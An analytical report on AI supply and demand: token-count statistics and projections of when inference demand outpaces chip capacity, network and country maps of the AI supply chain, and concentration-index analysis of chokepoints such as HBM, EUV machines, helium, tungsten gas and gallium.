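The two counts also imply different growth rates. China's National Bureau of Statistics reported 140 trillion tokens a day in April 2026, up 40% from the end of 2025, according to a headline listed in 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). If the bureau's figure belongs to the same series as the core measure, the core measure grew from 100 trillion to 175 trillion in half a year, a rate of about threefold a year. The wider count nearly quadrupled over the same six months, according to CAICT, a rate of close to 16-fold a year.

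By these numbers, the wider count was about 25% to 30% above the core count in December but almost three times the core count in June. Either use outside the official measure grew extremely fast or the wider count began to include more services.

China's computing capacity grew much more slowly than the wider count. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that AI computing capacity rose 177%, or 2.8-fold, in the year to June, and that the country's computing facilities had a utilization rate of 71.4%. The core count grew roughly in line with capacity. The wider count's growth would require the same chips to produce many more tokens, through better software, smaller models or less idle time.

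### When would demand overtake supply?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. In its projections, token capacity for a fixed model and request length grows at about the slower rate. If demand starts below supply and grows faster, the number of years until it catches up is:

years = ln(S / D) ÷ ln(g_D / g_S)

S and D are supply and demand at the start, g_S and g_D are the factors by which they grow each year, and ln is the natural logarithm.

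The result depends heavily on how one counts demand. Epoch AI compares the world's 5 billion tokens a second with its capacity figures, although the 5 billion presumably includes input tokens and the capacity figures don't. If there are 25 input tokens for each output token, the world produces only about 190 million output tokens a second. The table starts from each of these numbers and compares it with the capacity of 6 billion tokens a second for requests of the same length. It treats both as figures for the start of 2026. The last column uses the growth rate of Google's API.

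| Demand at the start | Demand grows 10-fold a year | Demand grows 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion a second (all tokens treated as output) | 2 months | 7 months |
| 190 million a second (output only) | 3.2 years | 11 years |

For a model of Kimi's size on these chips, 190 million is the better starting point, and from there demand catches up with supply in 2029 at the earliest. The date depends most on how fast demand grows. If demand grows tenfold a year, halving capacity brings the date forward by only eight months, while slowing demand growth to 4.6-fold delays it by about eight years. Epoch AI notes that in the short term, while memory bandwidth is the main limit, supply can grow by closer to 4.1-fold a year than 3.4-fold. If that faster growth lasted, demand growing tenfold a year would catch up in 3.9 years instead of 3.2.

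### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate covers only Blackwell chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Including other chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, would multiply it by at most 2.5 if they were as efficient as Blackwell.

Other omissions make the estimate too high. Epoch AI does not subtract the many chips that labs use for training and research. Some of the chips had been sold but not yet installed. Demand also varies over the day, so a provider with enough capacity for the busiest hour has idle chips at night.

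Kimi is also cheaper to run than the leading closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 7.5 times as expensive per output token. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin and that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to serve as Kimi.

By a rough calculation, these corrections could reduce the 6 billion to 1 billion. Counting all chips first raises the figure to 15 billion. If training and research take half of that, 7.5 billion is left. This falls to 2 billion if every user wants a model as expensive to run as GPT-5.5, and to 1 billion if average use is half of peak use. Both one-half figures are invented. The final 1 billion is still about five times the world's output of 190 million, but at tenfold growth demand would reach that level in a year and a half, around the middle of 2027.

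Token counts can't directly measure a shortage, because companies report only the tokens they produced. When customers want more tokens than providers can produce, providers raise prices, limit use or offer a smaller model. Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models off-peak. Average prices of Chinese models nearly doubled in 2026, according to 金融界, though that followed a two-year price war. Individual companies can therefore run short of capacity for their best models even while the world has plenty of chips for smaller ones.

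Epoch AI concludes that a general shortage is probably near, especially for long requests, and that it would push ordinary users towards smaller, cheaper models. The largest models are under pressure, but the case for a general shortage depends on demand continuing to grow tenfold, which Google's recent figures don't support.

A fuller estimate would cover more chips and AI models and separate inference from training. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenomics Model* does this for hardware from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and for several types of use. However, SemiAnalysis sells it to institutional clients, so outsiders can't easily check its results.

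### Is the token a useful unit for policy?

The work required per token varies greatly. In the GB200 rack example, an output token takes four times as much computing as an input token, and output tokens account for nearly all the memory traffic. The work also grows with the length of the request and the size of the model. 观察者网 calls the token the "digital electricity" of the computing age, but the comparison is misleading because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy everywhere.

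Suppose one country processes 100 trillion tokens a day with a model that uses 10 billion parameters per token, and another processes 20 trillion with a model that uses 100 billion. The first country processes five times as many tokens, but the second does twice as much computing, ignoring the computation for attention. A government that ranked the two by tokens would therefore wrongly conclude that the first uses more computing capacity.

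Token counts are also a poor measure of how much people benefit from AI. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort. Thompson notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens per request as the model before it, partly because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Google could therefore have reported a 17-fold increase in tokens even if people had sent the same requests to both models.

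According to 观察者网, an everyday question uses about 1,000 tokens, while a coding agent uses about 7 million in a day. The agent's day of work may well be worth more than a single answer, but the token count alone doesn't make it worth 7,000 times as much. Spending doesn't track token counts either. In September 2026, Chinese models processed 65% of the tokens on OpenRouter but received only 30% of developers' spending there.

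Tokens are still a useful unit when the model and the type of request stay the same. A cloud company can use them to compare two chips, and an analyst can use them to estimate how many coding agents a data centre could run with a particular model. Token counts are also a reasonable early sign of growth within one service, as long as the provider says when it changes models.

Computing capacity and memory bandwidth are safer measures than token counts for comparing countries because they don't depend on which models people use. A government that also wants token data should ask companies to list input, reused input and output tokens separately for each model. Many providers already record this split for billing because they charge a different price for each type.

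## What do maps of companies and countries add?

Anthropic rents many of the chips it uses from Amazon and Google, which have also invested in it. A count of those chips leaves out both facts. Two maps from November 2026 record dependencies that quantities omit. One links companies and other organisations to each other, and the other links countries to parts of the supply chain.

### A network built from news about deals

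Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, built a network in which each node is an organisation and each link is a relationship between two organisations. A supply link runs from the supplier to the customer, and an investment link runs from the investor to the company it funds. Partnership links usually have no direction. An organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs for the other's AI work, so Nvidia is downstream of TSMC but upstream of OpenAI.

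The search started from 36 model developers, including OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba. For each month since November 2022, software searched Google for each developer's name together with words such as "partnership", "alliance", "investment" or "acquisition". It also searched TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. A language model then read each page twice, picked out pairs of organisations, and labelled the type, direction and status of each relationship.

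This produced over 13,000 documents. Cen and colleagues merged different names for the same company, so DeepMind counts as Google, and dropped organisations with fewer than three extracted relationships. They counted each type of relationship between two organisations at most once per month, however many articles reported it. The result has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

To test the language model, 50 random relationships were compared with the original pages. Of these, 45 were correct, four could not be checked, and one had the wrong status. The model therefore seems to invent few relationships. But the test did not cover the direction of the links, which matters for working out who is upstream, and it could not reveal relationships that the search had missed.

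The monthly count of links partly measures how often journalists write about a relationship. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, have an investment link in all 48 months because articles kept mentioning Microsoft's earlier investments.

### Who is central?

Cen and colleagues rank organisations by four measures. The simplest is the number of links an organisation has. Betweenness is the share of the shortest routes between other organisations that pass through the one being ranked. PageRank gives a high score to organisations that receive links from other high-scoring ones. The last measure is the number of organisations one or two steps downstream.

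| Organisation | Links | Betweenness | PageRank | Organisations within two steps downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.044 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.034 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 1,598 |

OpenAI's first place by PageRank probably reflects how much money and computing it receives from other large companies.

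The downstream counts are the least reliable. In one example, OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud, and Google Cloud supplies models to the consulting firm Bain, so Bain is two steps downstream of OpenAI. But Google Cloud gives Bain early access to Google's own models, which Bain would still have if OpenAI disappeared.

The counts in the table also mix links that point in opposite directions. A "dependency" link runs from the user to the supplier, the reverse of a supply link. For example, the memory maker SK Hynix uses Nvidia's software to simulate its factories, and the resulting link makes Nvidia look like SK Hynix's customer. Nvidia loses its lead when only supply links are counted, with 1,017 organisations within two steps, compared with 1,019 for Google and 1,018 for Amazon.

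### Who is upstream?

For this, Cen and colleagues use SpringRank, a method that places every organisation on a single scale. In its basic form, it chooses the scores s that make this sum as small as possible:

sum of w × (s_supplier − s_customer − 1)²

The formula has one term for each supplier-customer pair, where w is the number of links between them. SpringRank places each supplier as close as possible to one point above its customer. If A supplies B and B supplies nothing to A, A is one point above B. If A supplies B in three separate months and B supplies A in one, the best compromise puts A half a point above B. SpringRank can therefore handle loops, which would make a simple ordering impossible.

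TSMC has the highest score, 1.60, followed by other suppliers of chips and data centres. US federal agencies (−0.70) and Uber (−0.65) are near the bottom. The ranking broadly matches the order of production. However, the score measures how one-sidedly a company supplies others, not how important it is. The data-centre company Crusoe scores 1.25, above the chip designer Broadcom at 1.14.

ASML is missing from the top of this list and from the tables of the most central organisations, although TSMC cannot make leading chips without ASML's machines. Cen and colleagues mention ASML mainly as an investor in Mistral, one of the 36 developers from which they began their search.

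### Is the network concentrated?

The best-connected tenth of companies hold 80% of all relationships between companies. Their share is 86% in computing hardware, 85% in models and 71% in data. Cen and colleagues conclude that the supply chain is highly concentrated.

Some of this concentration comes from starting the search with 36 developers. The 15 organisations with the most links are all among those developers or belong to them. ASML and Tokyo Electron would surely have ranked much higher if the search had started with 36 makers of chipmaking equipment.

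The measure also treats buyers and sellers alike, which can hide a monopoly. Suppose only one company sells a machine, and it makes one sale to each of five customers. Each sale counts once for the seller and once for the buyer, so the seller has half of the total and each customer has a tenth. The resulting HHI is about the same as for a market with three equal companies, even though there is only one supplier.

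Cen and colleagues also say that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. Inequality between companies and the share of the top tenth have both increased since late 2023. The number of equal-sized companies that would give the same HHI has also tended to rise, which means less concentration, although Cen and colleagues count it as evidence of more. Both trends can occur because the network is growing. The top tenth is 100 companies in a network of 1,000 but 300 in a network of 3,000, so the group's share can rise even if the shares of the very largest companies fall.

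### Bridges are not the same as chokepoints

Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints using an algorithm that sorts the network into communities, which are groups whose members have many links to each other. One community contains OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Another contains Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. The communities overlap a lot, and 55% of links run between them.

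Cen and colleagues then count each organisation's neighbours outside its own community. Google has 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and Nvidia 443. They argue that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies because the companies connect groups that would otherwise have little contact.

Counting a company's neighbours in other communities is a good way to find companies that deal with many parts of the industry, but a chokepoint depends on whether customers have an alternative. In computing hardware, Nvidia has 165 such neighbours, OpenAI has 28 and TSMC has 27. OpenAI and TSMC have almost the same count, but OpenAI buys most of its hardware, while TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. A company with very few customers can be a chokepoint if those customers cannot buy from anyone else.

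### Circular financing

In circular financing, money that a company invests comes back to it, either directly or through other companies. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

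Cen and colleagues give eight examples of close or circular relationships but do not estimate how common they are. Nvidia invested in xAI, whose Colossus system ran on 100,000 Nvidia H100s. In a longer chain, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

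These links do not show that the same money circulated among the companies. Microsoft's stake in G42 equals less than 1% of OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, and the more than $13 billion Microsoft has invested directly in OpenAI equals about 5%. Most of the $250 billion therefore has to come from elsewhere.

An automatic search for loops could also miss the simplest cases. Nvidia's investment in xAI and its supply of chips to xAI both appear as links from Nvidia to xAI. xAI's payment for the chips goes back to Nvidia, but the network has no separate link for it. To trace money, an analyst has to reverse the supply links first.

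The size of an investment also matters, but the network's link counts don't measure it, and sources sometimes disagree about it. In February 2026, one article described a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which Nvidia's chief executive said had never been a commitment. Another article from the same day said Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion.

Ties like these affect regulation as well as finance. A cloud company that owns part of an AI lab could lose money by cutting off the lab's access to chips after a safety failure. In Marketplace's *Circular spaghetti* (2026), the researcher David Widder describes the supply chain as full of mixed incentives and doubts that the companies in charge of it will police themselves.

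### What the search misses

Cen and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and say that the choice of the 36 developers probably matters most, because it biases the data towards companies close to those developers. The researchers searched in English, from San Francisco, and could not read many paywalled pages. Public documents also leave out private deals and overrepresent famous companies.

Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, the three sites with extra searches, supplied about 45% of the extracted relationships. About 80% of the monthly links have only one supporting document. The search terms also favour announcements of deals over ordinary purchases, which companies seldom publicise.

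*The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) says that many companies deliberately keep their suppliers secret. It also notes that Nvidia's report on conflict minerals lists 259 companies as sources of tantalum, tin and gold. A search for partnerships and acquisitions would find few of these companies, so a missing link on a map is poor evidence that two companies do no business with each other.

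### Headquarters and territory

The second map, from *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), shows where countries take part in the chain. It divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is a single input, service or condition, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity.

A country can hold a position in an element in two ways. It has a headquarters position if a company based there supplies the element, even if the company produces it abroad. It has a territorial position if anyone, including a foreign company, mines, makes or provides the element there.

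Switzerland has nine headquarters positions and one territorial position. Vietnam has one headquarters position and four territorial ones, including plants that assemble and test chips for other companies. An analyst who looked only at headquarters or only at factories would nearly overlook one of these countries.

A government's options depend on whether its country is home to the companies or the factories. Switzerland can tax and regulate its companies, but a foreign government could close the factories they use abroad. Vietnam can inspect the plants on its territory or offer them cheap land and power, but a foreign owner may decide whether to expand them or move the work elsewhere. Liu and Turobov warn that having either the companies or the factories doesn't prove that a government controls the activity.

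A government can also have influence without either kind of position. The American memory rule of December 2024 covered memory that South Korean companies made in South Korea, because the companies used American equipment.

The number of positions is also a poor measure of size. A country gets one position for an element whether it has several suppliers or a single company that supplies the whole world. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines therefore adds no more to the Dutch total than a small supplier of another element would.

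### What do national strategies leave out?

Liu and Turobov compare the 137 elements with 117 policy documents and regulations from the EU, the OECD and most of the 47 countries and territories in the study. About a third of all references to elements concern four of them: public subsidies, standards and governance bodies, rules on where data is held, and national or specialised datasets. If the references were spread evenly across all 137 elements, those four would account for about 3%.

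About a third of the elements, roughly 46, appear in none of the documents. Liu and Turobov argue that governments focus on familiar things at the end of the chain, such as language models and investment, and overlook materials, chip design, packaging and networking hardware.

Liu and Turobov separate policies that fund, restrict, monitor, require or facilitate an activity from those that only state a goal. A country also may not yet have a capability that its policies mention. India's policies name eight elements related to talent, for example, but India does not necessarily hold a position in all eight.

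Omissions from a country's strategy are also hard to interpret. The review covers only a few documents per country on average, so a government may deal with helium or packaging in a mining or trade policy outside the sample. Some elements may need no policy because companies already supply them cheaply. An omission is more worrying when the country's own companies or factories supply the element, since the government may not realise that it has something to protect or bargain with.

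The map could also help governments choose partners. The United States and China have positions in most layers, while many other countries are in only one or two. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues that middle powers gain more from combining complementary strengths than from trying to become independent in AI. For example, a country that assembles chips could look for a partner with packaging technology. It would still need to know how much the partner can produce.

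### What can a government do with each map?

A company map is most useful for questions about particular organisations. In the talk *AI Supply Chains*, Cen argues that mapping dependencies can help show which organisations policies should target. For example, one entry in the data records that ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, an arrangement that national chip totals would not reveal. An official considering limits on Chinese access to American models could open the source, check whether the arrangement still exists, and ask Microsoft about it.

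The country map is better for comparing a strategy with what companies and factories already do. It can show a ministry that it has overlooked a local packaging plant, but the count of positions does not identify the plant's customers. The company map might include some of those customers if a news article or press release has mentioned them.

Maps of companies and countries don't show how much losing a supplier would matter. Suppose an AI lab rents 90,000 chips from one cloud company and 10,000 from another. If the larger supplier fails and the smaller one has no spare chips, the lab is left with 10,000. If the smaller one has 30,000 spare, the lab can have 40,000. The company map could look the same in both cases, with one link from each supplier to the lab. Similarly, the effect of losing a country's production depends on how much the country makes, who else could make the same products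 and how quickly they could do so.

For example, when China lost access to Samsung memory after the December 2024 rule, the company map might have lost a few supply links, while South Korea would have kept its position in memory on the country map. But Patel and colleagues expected China's stockpile to delay the effect on Huawei's production by about a year. To predict that delay, an analyst needed to know how large the stockpile was and how quickly Huawei was using it.

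## Which links are chokepoints, and what makes them so?

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores every link in the chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. The scores run from about 1,150 for the use of AI models to the maximum of 10,000 for EUV machines. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

A score can't show how much harm a supplier could do by withholding its product. That also depends on whether buyers can do without it, how long their stocks last, how soon somebody else could supply it, and whether the supplier is willing to lose the sales.

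### One index for the whole chain

The HHI is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. Akimitsu puts the largest HBM supplier's share at about 57%. The published score follows if the other two suppliers hold 22% and 21%:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. The result is 2.4 for HBM, 8.7 for model use, and 1.02 for gallium, a metal used in some chips.

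The scores are minimums because Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers when a source gives only their combined share. For example, TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging gives a score of 8,100, but the true score would be 8,200 if one company held the other 10%.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply upstream. However, the downstream scores measure concentration among companies, while the mineral scores measure it among countries. The table adds country scores for the other links, calculated from Akimitsu's market-share figures and the location of each company's headquarters.

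| Link | HHI by company | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 1,149 | about 5,400 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | at least 3,969 |
| HBM | 4,174 | about 6,600 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| EUV machines | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Gallium | not available | 9,804 |

When concentration is measured by country at every link, the index is less than twice as high for gallium as for model use, rather than more than eight times as high. The upstream links are still the most concentrated.

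The column that matters depends on who could deny access. Chinese gallium refiners may compete with each other for foreign customers, but the Chinese government can block all their exports with one licensing rule. The three largest cloud companies also compete with each other, and they are all under the American government's authority.

The score also depends on how an analyst defines the market. EUV machines alone score 10,000, but they are only part of the chipmaking equipment market, where Akimitsu reports only that five companies hold 70%. If those five had equal shares, the equipment market could score as low as 980. Akimitsu argues for defining the market around a step that buyers can't replace. This is right for finding chokepoints, since a fab that needs an EUV machine can't use an etching machine instead.

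### Model use may be much more concentrated

Akimitsu's figure for model use comes from a single day on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026, when no company had as much as a fifth of the traffic. OpenRouter exists to make switching between models easy, so its customers probably spread their use more widely than other users do. Its figures also leave out people who use a lab's own chatbot and companies that buy directly from a lab.

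Google's own token count suggests that the OpenRouter figure could be far off. Its 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May were about 24% of Exponential View's estimate for the world, but 57% of Goldman Sachs's. A 57% share alone would put the HHI above 3,200, well into the highly concentrated range. Akimitsu labels the OpenRouter figure a proxy, and it is too weak to show that the model market is competitive.

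### A higher price or no supply at all

Concentration lets a supplier raise its price as well as withhold its product. How much a higher price matters depends on the input's share of the buyer's costs:

θ = p × x / C

Here p is the input's price, x is the amount used in each unit of the product, and C is the total cost of making one unit. A 1% rise in the input's price raises the unit cost by θ percent. For large price rises, the rule gives an upper limit on the cost increase, because buyers may find ways to use less of the input.

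Suppose the components of an AI chip cost $5,000. HBM accounts for about 63% of component costs, or $3,150, so a 50% rise in its price would add $1,575, or 31.5%, to the total. If the chip needed 50 cents' worth of gallium, a 50% rise in gallium's price would add 25 cents, or 0.005%.

If the company lost its supply of either gallium or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though, it could make no chips. A gallium supplier can do serious harm only by stopping deliveries, while HBM suppliers can also do harm by charging more, because chip designers spend so much on memory. Akimitsu therefore goes too far in generalising the gallium case to the whole chain.

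Gallium is also a doubtful example for AI chips. *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* (Gormley, Boullenois and Melton, 2026) lists its uses as LEDs, solar cells, high-frequency electronics, and chips made of gallium compounds instead of silicon. The computing and memory dies in an AI chip are silicon. Data centres can contain gallium in power supplies and optical links, but Akimitsu doesn't estimate how much they need or say whether they could do without it.

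Specialty gases are a better example of a cheap input that a fab can't do without. In ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips*, Carl Jackson, who has worked in the gas industry for over 25 years, says a fab needs about 60 gases and chemicals and can't skip any of them. A gas that costs the fab $100,000 a year can stop production if it runs out.

Jackson puts all the gases together at around 10% of a chip's cost. But *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), which Jackson wrote with the historian Chris Miller for the American Enterprise Institute, describes a specialty gas and chemical industry worth about $5 billion supporting a $1 trillion chip industry, a ratio of only 0.5%. The 10% may include nitrogen and other bulk gases, and it is a share of costs rather than sales, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap. A 50% rise in all gas prices would add 5% to a chip's cost if the 10% figure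 is right, and much less if the true share is closer to 0.5%.

### Helium became scarce although no supplier withheld it

Fabs use helium mainly for cooling. In 2026 the Iran war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off supplies from Qatar. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) puts the loss at about 30% of the world's supply, while Jackson says Qatar's plant had about 15% of world capacity. Even a 30% share adds only 900 points to an HHI, so Qatar would not stand out as a danger on Akimitsu's scale. The index measures how concentrated production is, but doesn't account for the routes the product travels.

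The loss was serious because the world had little spare helium and buyers can't easily store it. Helium travels at −269°C in containers that cost about $1 million each, and Jackson says it has to reach the user within 45 days, after which losses begin. Marketplace notes that other non-reactive gases exist but would cost far more. Helium makes up little of a fab's costs, so by the cost-share rule a fab could afford an expensive substitute. The harder problem may be getting enough of the substitute and adapting the machines to it.

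The shortage hit China too. Qatar supplied well over half of China's helium imports, according to Trivium China's *Beyond export controls*, and the Chinese state keeps no helium reserve. Chinese spot prices for the purest grade rose 110% after the end of February. Jackson considers helium the biggest gap in China's supply of chip materials, because China's natural gas contains very little of it. He expects China to close the gap eventually.

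Asian chipmakers have turned to American helium, which creates a new concentration risk (Wang, 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*). The United States now lists helium as a critical material because of its role in chipmaking (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

### Tungsten gas and the time it takes to switch

China produces 79% of the world's tungsten. Fabs use a gas made from it, tungsten hexafluoride, to deposit tungsten inside chips. Relations between China and Japan worsened after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, commented on Taiwan in November 2025. In February 2026 China banned exports of goods with possible military uses to 20 Japanese companies, and by April Japan's tungsten imports from China were down 50% on the year before, the South China Morning Post reported.

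Japan's two producers of the gas planned to stop making it in July. Sinolytics' *Targeted cut* warned that this threatened a quarter of the world's supply and called the gas irreplaceable for advanced logic chips, HBM and storage memory. The price of the gas had tripled in a year, to more than 1,700 yuan ($251) a kilogram.

Bazilian, Matisek and Owens wrote in mid-July 2026 that chipmakers could still get the gas despite the reported Japanese exits (*China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*). They think the deeper problem is qualification, the tests a chipmaker runs before using a new supplier's gas in production, which take 18 to 24 months. A fab with one month's stock that loses its only qualified supplier could be without the gas for 17 to 23 months, even if another company has plenty to sell.

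AEI therefore recommends qualifying second suppliers in advance. This costs far less than building a new industry and removes most of the wait, provided the second supplier doesn't depend on the same tungsten supply.

China may also gain customers from the shortage. TrendForce's *Peric Special Gases Drives China's Tungsten Gas Push Amid Memory Boom* (2026) describes a Chinese producer's push into the market for the same gas while Korean and Japanese suppliers raised their prices by 70% to 90%. If chipmakers switch to Chinese suppliers, they will depend on China for the finished gas as well as the tungsten.

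### Spare capacity helps only if its owner will sell

Fabs use nitrogen trifluoride to clean their machines. When an explosion closed a Japanese plant that made the gas in 2024, the effect on chipmakers was small, according to Jackson, because other producers had spare capacity and could ship the gas in ordinary $50 cylinders. Chipmakers had similarly coped in 2022, when war disrupted neon supplies from Ukraine and Russia.

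Much of the spare capacity for nitrogen trifluoride is in China. One Chinese producer can make 55,000 tonnes a year, while all of China needs about 8,000. That surplus can replace the output of a plant lost in Japan, but it can't help if China stops exporting. Jackson claims that a halt in Chinese exports would shut Taiwan's fabs, and that Taiwan is "100% reliant" on Chinese supply chains.

The claim is hard to reconcile with Jackson's remark in the same interview that a typical fab buys gases from everywhere except, probably, China. He may mean indirect dependence, since China controls 70% of the world's fluorspar, the mineral at the start of the supply chain for these gases, and fabs rarely know where their suppliers' fluorine came from. Taiwan's dependence is probably large, but the 100% figure is not based on a measurement.

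Fabs can't protect themselves by stockpiling either, because safety permits limit how much they can keep of dangerous substances such as hydrofluoric acid, often to about a month's needs. Fluorspar is a rock and much easier to store, which is one reason AEI proposes mineral reserves. A reserve would still need a plant outside China to turn the rock into gas.

### How hard are minerals to replace?

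China's position in minerals comes more from the plants it has built than from its geology. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to compare how concentrated reserves (deposits that companies could profitably mine today), mining and refining are across countries.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
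| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |

For all four minerals, refining is more concentrated than mining, and mining is more concentrated than reserves. They matter to AI mainly because they are used in wiring, batteries, motors and power generation.

Other countries could therefore build competing plants, but it would take years. A new mine commonly takes a decade or more from discovery to production. Investors also hesitate to fund a refinery that a dominant rival can drive out of business by cutting prices. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived.

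Despite gallium's near-maximum score, its supply may be easier to replace than that of many other minerals. Gallium occurs in aluminium ore, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, an intermediate product in making aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. To recover more, they would need extra equipment but no new mine. Tungsten scores only 6,242, but Akimitsu finds no comparably easy way to replace its supply, and its substitutes mostly reduce the amount needed.

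One proposed remedy is a price floor, which would protect new refineries from being undercut. Akimitsu supports price floors or guaranteed purchases. Gormley and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group warn that a floor would raise costs for manufacturers and could drive them out of the participating countries. They write that Japan's effort to rely less on Chinese rare earths seems to have pushed magnet makers abroad, where they could use Chinese inputs.

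The cost-share rule explains much of this disagreement. A price floor that doubled the cost of gallium would hardly affect a company that makes AI servers, but it could ruin one that makes gallium wafers or magnets, because minerals account for far more of its costs. A government that wants a price floor would have to compensate those companies, as Gormley and colleagues suggest, or the new refinery would lose its customers.

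### Who depends on whom?

New refineries would not remove China's leverage over the goods made from minerals. China often exports more of a mineral inside goods than as raw or refined material. In 2024, for example, it exported 190 tonnes of gallium inside wafers and 101 tonnes as metal. Antimony is an exception, since China exported less of it in flame retardants, its main use, than as raw or refined material.

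Gormley and colleagues find that China also leads the production of many optical and electrical goods that contain critical minerals, including fibre-optic cables, high-voltage cables, solar inverters and infrared lenses. Data centres need the cables to carry data and power but have little use for infrared lenses, so a long list of Chinese strengths can exaggerate the risk to AI.

American fabs buy little directly from China. Just over 5% of their equipment and materials originates there, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry 2026, Semafor). Their purchases total about $27 billion a year (Liang and Wang 2026, *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*), so the Chinese share is about $1.4 billion. As with gases, spending is a poor guide to the damage a cutoff would do.

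Ruberry also writes that China possesses some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs. That matches China's share of processing, but by Akimitsu's figures the country has only about half of the reserves.

Liang and Wang report that 95% of American chipmakers' purchases come from companies based in the United States, Europe or Japan, but that only 68% of the goods are made there. At least $7 billion worth of goods a year therefore comes from companies based in those regions but is made elsewhere.

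China depends on foreign suppliers for other links. It can't buy EUV machines, and its chipmakers relied on Korean HBM. Miller said in a talk at Carnegie Mellon University that China has only a small part of the chip supply chain and still can't make the most advanced equipment and chips. The United States has the largest share but also relies on Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and China for critical links.

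The two sides' leverage works at different speeds. A fab may have to close within weeks if it stops receiving a gas, but it can keep using the machines it has if it stops receiving new ones. EUV machines are harder to replace than gallium, however, because only ASML has managed to build them, while other countries already know how to refine gallium. This is one reason to think that controls on semiconductors will outlast China's leverage over rare earths, as Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke*.

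### Using a chokepoint can weaken it

A seller loses little revenue by withholding a cheap input. Gallium is such a small share of costs that a price rise is harmless to buyers, but this also means China would lose little revenue by banning exports. Even at an assumed $1,000 a kilogram, the 101 tonnes of gallium metal that China exported in 2024 would be worth $101 million, while the world spent about $35 billion on HBM in 2025.

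China used this leverage gradually. In 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports, at first with a presumption of approval, according to CSIS's *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains*. In 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States. Companies have since announced gallium recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

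American controls have had a similar effect, according to *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026). A threat to cut off supplies gives customers a reason to pay more for an alternative, and an actual cutoff gives them a stronger one. Governments may therefore get more from a chokepoint if they save it for their most important disputes.

### Should governments spread chokepoints out or preserve them?

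Spreading production out protects the world against accidents, wars and coercion. In *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*, Ford argues that the United States should invest in some diversification of chip manufacturing. Extra plants would limit the damage from a disaster, and the industry could expand them quickly afterwards. TSMC does most advanced packaging in Taiwan, which Jackson, who lives there, calls perhaps the worst place to put a chip industry because of its earthquakes, scarce resources and political risks.

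Spreading production across more sites reduces the risk of losing all of it, even if the new plants are no safer. If one site makes everything and has a hypothetical 2% chance of a long closure each year, the world has a 2% chance of losing all production. With two independent sites that each have the same risk and make half the output, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 4%, but the chance of losing both falls to 0.04%. The sites have to be truly independent, so a second plant that needs the same Chinese gas as the first offers less protection.

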